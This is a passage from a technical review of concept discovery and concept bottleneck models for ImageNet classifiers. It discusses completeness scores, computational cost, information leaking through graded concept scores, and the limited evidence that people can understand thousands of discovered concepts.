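| ACE on GoogLeNet, Huang and colleagues | 143 | Separately | 1,211 in total |
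| ICE, Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | Separately | 5 to 50 per class |
| Chormai and colleagues | 50 | Separately | 4 subspaces per class |
| MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues | 10 | Separately | About 5 per class for a completeness of 0.5 |
| HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues | 10 | Separately | Depends on the number of segments |
| Yeh and colleagues | 50 kinds of animal, with a network pretrained on ImageNet | Together | 53 in total |
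| Kůr and colleagues | 1,000 | Together | 5 to 50 in total |

Explaining each of ImageNet's thousand classes separately doesn't explain the whole classification task. Suppose a method returns a single concept for "police van", the average activation of all police van photographs, and replaces each van's activation with it. With a linear head, the class scores of the average activation are the averages of the photographs' class scores, so "police van" will almost certainly score highest. The head then classifies every rebuilt van correctly, even though we can't learn from the concept what distinguishes a police van from an ambulance. The test uses police van concepts to rebuild police vans, so the correct class is already built into the activations the head receives.

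Pooling the classes' separate concept sets doesn't solve the problem. Three concepts per class would make 3,000 directions, but the last layer of a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 dimensions. The pooled set would probably span the whole space and get a full completeness score regardless of what the concepts meant.

### What becomes expensive

Some methods are used only on small sets of images because the computation they need grows quickly. With a 7 × 7 grid, fifty photographs provide 2,450 patch activations, and ImageNet's whole training set provides about 63 million. Sparse subspace clustering, which MCD uses, writes each activation as a combination of others, so the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of activations, from 6 million for the fifty photographs to about 4 quadrillion for the training set.

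K-means needs much less computation. With 25,000 centres (25 per class), one round over the 63 million activations takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, or some minutes on a modern graphics card. Factorisation and sparse autoencoders can also process the activations in batches. Computation is therefore an obstacle for particular algorithms but not for concept discovery in general.

Shapley values are harder to scale. For 3,000 concepts, an exact ConceptSHAP calculation would cover 2³⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Sampling avoids this, but if the concepts have a total completeness of 1, their average share is only 0.0003. An accuracy of 79% measured on 50,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.0018, six times the average share. Comparing subsets on the same photographs reduces this noise, but ranking thousands of concepts by such small differences would still take many samples. Calculating shares separately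 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would produce three million numbers.

Someone then has to name the concepts. At one minute each, a person would need 50 hours to look once at 3,000 concepts and 137 hours for 8,192. Automatic naming takes little effort, but people still need time to check the names.

### Predicting through discovered concepts

The best evidence for a shared set of concepts comes from concept bottleneck models, which predict the class only from concept scores. Most start from a list of concepts that people or a language model wrote. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) introduces the unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM), which instead uses concepts discovered in a trained network.

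The ImageNet concepts come from applying non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the last layer of a ResNet-50, with 3,000 concepts kept in total across all classes. A photograph's score for each concept is the cosine of the angle between its activation and the concept's direction, rescaled to a common range. The model then subtracts a learned threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero. Suppose a photograph has scores of 2.4 for "fur", 1.1 for "long ears" and 0.3 for "sand", and the thresholds are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The scores become 1.8, 0.6 and 0, so "sand" has no effect on the prediction. A new linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the remaining scores for each class.

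The threshold limits how many concepts affect each prediction, which sparse weights alone don't achieve. Designers of bottleneck models often give each class non-zero weights for only a few concepts. But a prediction compares all 1,000 classes, and a concept with zero weight for one class may have a non-zero weight for another. The threshold reduced the number of concepts affecting each prediction from nearly all 3,000 to an average of 21.

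In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They used CC3M, a separate collection of captioned images, so the concepts didn't come from ImageNet photographs. This gave 8,192 concepts for the CLIP version with a ResNet-50. They then trained linear classifiers on the concept scores for ImageNet and three other data sets, using the same concepts for all four.

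The table compares the ImageNet accuracy of these models with that of a reference model. For UCBM, the reference is the original network. CLIP has no ImageNet classifier of its own, so its reference is a linear classifier trained on the full activation. Neither paper reports completeness values, so these are calculated from the published accuracies using the formula of Yeh and colleagues and a chance level of 0.1%.

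| Model | Concepts | Active per photograph | Accuracy | Reference | Completeness (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBM, Schrodi and colleagues | 3,000 | 21 | 79.0% | 80.9% | 0.977 |
| UCBM without thresholds and dropout | 3,000 | 2,999.5 | 79.6% | 80.9% | 0.984 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, Rao and colleagues | 8,192 | – | 72.9% | 73.3% | 0.995 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | – | – | 79.5% | 80.2% | 0.991 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | – | – | 83.6% | 83.9% | 0.996 |

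The result with 21 active concepts is the most impressive because the classifier used only 0.7% of the concepts at a time and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Label-free CBM, an earlier bottleneck model with predefined concepts, reached 78.1% accuracy and used more than 4,200 concepts per photograph. A shared set of discovered concepts can therefore support accurate classification across all 1,000 classes.

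However, 3,000 concepts are enough for three per class, and some may do little more than detect a single class. Schrodi and colleagues found that sparse weights made the classifier rely too much on a single concept, so they randomly hid concepts during training (the dropout in the table). We would expect this reliance if some concepts were nearly enough to identify the class. A concept like "Angora rabbit" would make the prediction accurate without explaining it, much like using a class weight vector as a concept in MCD. Counting how many classes share each concept would help rule this out.

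### A new classifier is not the old head

These models all replace the head of the network with a new classifier, which may use different information. Suppose a layer stores texture in its first number and shape in its second, and either is enough to distinguish zebras from horses. The original head has the weights (1, 0), so it uses only texture. A discovery method finds only the shape direction (0, 1). A new classifier trained on the shape scores is as accurate as the original network, so the calculated completeness is 1, even though the original head ignores shape. If we rebuild the activation from the shape concept alone, its first number is 0, and the original head can't distinguish the two animals.

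A recovery map trained on labels could learn to turn shape scores into texture values, which would hide the same mistake. Kůr and colleagues used a stricter test, rebuilding the activation from fixed directions. With at most 50 concepts for all 1,000 classes, the error in the predicted class's score averaged about 6 points. A small shared set therefore doesn't reproduce the original outputs closely, but this result doesn't show how well thousands of concepts would do.

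For UCBM, the useful version of this test would rebuild each activation from its 21 active concepts and pass the result to the ResNet-50's own head. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because two models that classify 80.9% and 79.0% of the photographs correctly could agree on as few as 60% of them. If agreement is low, the concepts may be sufficient to classify the photographs without explaining how this network does it.

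The evidence from CLIP is even weaker as an explanation of an existing ImageNet classifier, because CLIP doesn't come with one. It can classify photographs without further training by comparing each one with the class names, which is the closest thing it has to a classification head. With the ResNet-50, this method reached 59.6% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the trained linear classifier. Rao and colleagues used the method on rebuilt activations to choose their autoencoder for the ResNet-50, but their main results come from the newly trained classifiers. Those results show that the concept scores retain most of the information in CLIP's activations that a linear classifier can use, but not how CLIP itself would use the concepts.

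### Random concepts and hidden information

The models in the table also have more concepts than the activation has dimensions. UCBM has 3,000 concepts for 2,048 dimensions, and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP has 8,192 for 1,024. *VLG-CBM* proves that with this many concepts, even random ones keep everything a linear classifier could use, provided the concept scores are plain dot products. This condition excludes UCBM's thresholds and the autoencoder's ReLU. But the theorem fits UCBM without thresholds fairly closely, so the 79.6% is little evidence that NMF found the right directions.

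With 3,000 concepts, NMF can also rebuild the activations perfectly by making each of the 2,048 channels its own concept and leaving the other 952 concepts unused, because the activations are never negative. Low reconstruction error therefore isn't evidence that NMF's concepts are any better than single channels, which researchers had hoped to improve on.

The model with 21 active concepts is a harder test, and random directions might do much worse there. Fair controls would train the same thresholds and classifier on 3,000 random directions or on the 2,048 channels, but neither Schrodi and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues include them. Schrodi and colleagues varied the number of concepts from half to five times the number of classes, and accuracy rose with the number of concepts. For ImageNet, the settings with 500 and 1,000 concepts are the most informative because they have fewer concepts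 than dimensions, but there too they compared their model with other bottleneck models rather than with these controls.

*VLG-CBM* proposes comparing models at the same "number of effective concepts", the average number of concepts with non-zero weights per class, to limit the advantage of large concept sets. Its own model takes its concepts from a language model and an object detector, so it isn't an example of concept discovery. With five concepts per class, its accuracy lead over earlier models was 4.3 to 51.1 percentage points across five data sets. When the paper averaged accuracy over several larger limits as well, the lead was 0.5 to 29.8 points. The smaller lead is consistent with the idea that allowing many concepts hides differences in their quality.

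Even a strict limit on the number of concepts doesn't limit how much information each score contains. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this best in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for concept bottleneck models. They trained models on PartImageNet, which covers 158 ImageNet classes and has labels for 40 parts, such as "bird wing" and "car side mirror". These parts can't distinguish most of the classes, so a classifier given the correct yes-or-no label for every part was only about 12% accurate. Bottleneck models that passed on yes-or-no predictions reached 9–10%.

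An otherwise ordinary bottleneck model that passed on graded scores reached 71%, close to the 77% of an unrestricted ResNet-50. It detected the parts with 99% accuracy, so the scores corresponded to their labels, but their exact values must also have contained much information about the class that the labels don't describe. These networks learned the parts and the classes together, so they could store extra information in the scores. A frozen network can't do this, so the effect may be smaller for UCBM, although UCBM has 3,000 graded scores instead of 40.

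The CLIP results may show the same problem. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder doesn't find very fine concepts, such as the body parts of birds. Yet the classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, which contains many bird species and dog breeds. Some of the detail needed to tell similar animals apart is probably in the precise mixture of scores, which a list of concept names would not show.

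### A catalogue for all 1,000 classes

*ConceptScope* comes closest to a shared catalogue of named concepts for ImageNet. It trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 directions on CLIP's patch activations for all 1.28 million training photographs. At the reported speed, this took about 22 hours on one graphics card. Discarding directions that never responded strongly or responded to too many photographs left 3,103. The language model GPT-4o then named each one from five example images, for about $7 in total.

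The researchers divide each class's concepts into those that are essential for recognising the class and those that merely occur with it. They use CLIP to measure the similarity between the class name and three versions of a photograph: the whole photograph, the photograph without the concept's region, and that region alone. Suppose the similarities are 0.28, 0.20 and 0.26. Dividing the whole photograph's similarity by the similarity without the region gives 0.28/0.20 = 1.4, and dividing the region's similarity by the whole photograph's gives 0.26/0.28 = 0.93. The average of the two ratios is about 1.16. Concepts with high averages count as essential.

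One test of this procedure used cut-out pictures of albatrosses. CLIP rated an albatross as more typical in front of an ocean than in front of a forest. Despite this association, the procedure scored "seabird" higher than "ocean" or "forest". "Seabird" scored 1.05 and 1.15 on the two backgrounds, and neither of the other concepts exceeded 0.88.

The catalogue is useful for studying the data. About 75% of the leatherback turtle photographs show the turtles on a beach, and the mannequins often wear necklaces. An analyst could use such findings to decide which shortcuts to test for in a classifier.

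To connect the catalogue with classifiers, the researchers grouped ImageNet's test photographs by the strength of their essential and commonly associated concepts, then ran 34 trained models on them. The models were most accurate when both kinds of concept were strong and least accurate when both were weak. We would expect this if the classifiers used both kinds, but weak scores may also mark difficult photographs, such as those where the object is small or partly hidden. Removing the associated concept from the same photographs would separate the two explanations.

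The catalogue also has no completeness score, and the researchers discarded about 90% of the directions, which may have contained information that a classifier needs. It is reasonable to call the catalogue an atlas of ImageNet's visual content as seen through CLIP, but the evidence doesn't establish which concepts an ImageNet classifier uses.

The researchers consider HU-MCD's segment-based concepts too coarse. Their own autoencoder finds finer distinctions, such as separate concepts for seat belts, bumpers and car accidents, but texture is one of its weaker areas. When they chose the best single direction for each labelled property, the average F₁ score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) was 0.83 for objects and 0.57 for textures. The researchers did not test segment-based concepts this way, so these scores don't show how much better the autoencoder is.

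### Whether people can understand thousands of concepts

Human ratings cover only a tiny part of these large sets of concepts. Rao and colleagues named each concept automatically, choosing the closest of 20,000 common English words in CLIP's shared space for text and images. They asked 22 people to judge 15 of the 8,192 concepts. Five came from the 2,000 whose directions matched their names best, five from the 2,000 with the worst matches, and five from the rest. Participants saw 12 images for each concept and rated whether the images had something in common and whether the name fitted.

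Concepts with well-matched names generally got good ratings, and the autoencoder's concepts were clearer than CLIP's original channels. Concepts with poorly matched names were much less consistent, and Rao and colleagues conclude that some directions don't correspond to anything interpretable. Five concepts are too few to estimate how many such directions there are. If three of the five were meaningless, the true share among the worst 2,000 could be from about 15% to 95%.

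A clear concept can still get a misleading name. Rao and colleagues found two concepts named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they removed the word "bridge" from the vocabulary, the names became "prague" and "lisbon". For a photograph of a junkyard, one of the most influential concepts was named "toaster", apparently because of the corroded metal.

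GPT-4o can give more specific names, but these need checking too. *ConceptScope* compared GPT-4o's names with those from another model, LLaVA-NeXT, and found an average similarity of 0.86 in one text-embedding space, where 1 means identical. A high score doesn't always mean that two names match closely, since "textured" and "knitted fringe" scored 0.81, and two models can also agree on the wrong name.

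Schrodi and colleagues inspected concepts by hand only in a case study of ImageNet's first ten classes, because labelling more would have taken too much work. In one example, the model misclassified an electric ray as a stingray. They labelled the concepts involved "blue dotted ray skin", "dotted ray skin" and "blue/green dots", among others, and gave one only a question mark. They then asked GPT-4o to correct the error by adjusting the classifier's weights. Its changes were often too large and caused new errors, so they used the test photographs to search for a smaller change that worked. The effect of a correction was therefore hard to predict even with ten classes and a label for nearly every concept.

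People can use a small set of named concepts to correct a model. In another experiment, Rao and colleagues trained a model to tell landbirds from waterbirds with only five concepts per class. All training photographs showed landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Removing concepts such as "forest" and "beach", and keeping those such as "sparrow" and "gull", raised accuracy from 71% to 87% for landbirds on water and from 58% to 71% for waterbirds on land. The names were accurate enough to guide this correction, but a person had only ten concepts to check.

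For larger sets, Alshami and colleagues tried to replace human judgement with automatic measures. They tested five bottleneck models that need no concept labels, including the one from *Discover-then-Name* (DN-CBM). The others were MSAE and the Concept Foundation Model (CFM), which use Matryoshka autoencoders, SALF-CBM, and D-CBM, which clusters image segments. The benchmark doesn't include the 1,000-class ImageNet task, so it has no accuracies to set beside those of UCBM. PartImageNet comes closest. They also measured concept quality on COCO's photographs of everyday scenes:

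| Model | Concepts | Ever active on PartImageNet | Active per photograph | Coherence on COCO | Concepts with several visual meanings on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | 6,144 | 1,260 | 616 | 0.185 | 61.7% |
| MSAE | 6,144 | 3,722 | 256 | 0.349 | 39.5% |
| CFM | 8,192 | 6,422 | 85 | 0.267 | 33.1% |
| SALF-CBM | 4,741 | – | All | 0.160 | 65.2% |
| D-CBM | – | – | All | 0.194 | 38.1% |

Some of these models would be hard to read because so many concepts are active at once. In DN-CBM, about half of the concepts that ever responded were active in a typical photograph. A prediction may still depend mainly on a few of them. When Alshami and colleagues deleted the most influential concepts first, accuracy usually collapsed after a small number were removed. They call this "output completeness", but the models use only concept scores, so the test measures how concentrated the evidence is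 rather than whether anything is missing.

Coherence is the similarity between the image regions that a concept highlights, as measured by DINOv2, a separate vision model. A value of 1 would mean that the regions all look the same, so the values in the table are low. For the last column, Alshami and colleagues took the 15 photographs with the highest scores for each concept and tested whether the highlighted regions fell into separate groups. The percentages depend heavily on how distinct the groups must be. When the groups had to be more distinct, nearly all concepts in every model appeared to have one meaning. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages, and it favours the Matryoshka autoencoders.

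An older measure, which uses a language model to describe the highlighted regions and scores how varied the descriptions are, ranked the same models differently. It placed CFM and MSAE among the least clear. Alshami and colleagues prefer their own measure, partly because it agrees with earlier reports that these two models have clear concepts. This is somewhat circular, particularly since the benchmark shares authors with three of the five models.

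They also asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts, which is better evidence. The new measure had a correlation of 0.51 with these judgements, compared with 0.18 for the older one. But the two correlations aren't directly comparable. The smaller one has the smaller p-value (0.002 against 0.023), so they must come from samples of different sizes. Even a correlation of 0.51 is too low for the measure to show whether a particular concept is clear to people.

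Automatic measures also take time. On PartImageNet's 2,405 test photographs, measuring coherence took 8 minutes for CFM and nearly 8 hours for D-CBM. At the same rate, measuring D-CBM's coherence on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would take about a week.

The claim that people can understand a concept set for the whole of ImageNet therefore remains unproven. Researchers could test it by drawing a few hundred concepts at random from a set like UCBM's, weighted by how often the classifier uses them, and asking people to name them and predict the model's decisions on new photographs. A random sample of 400 of the 3,000 concepts would be enough to estimate the share of understandable concepts to within about five percentage points.
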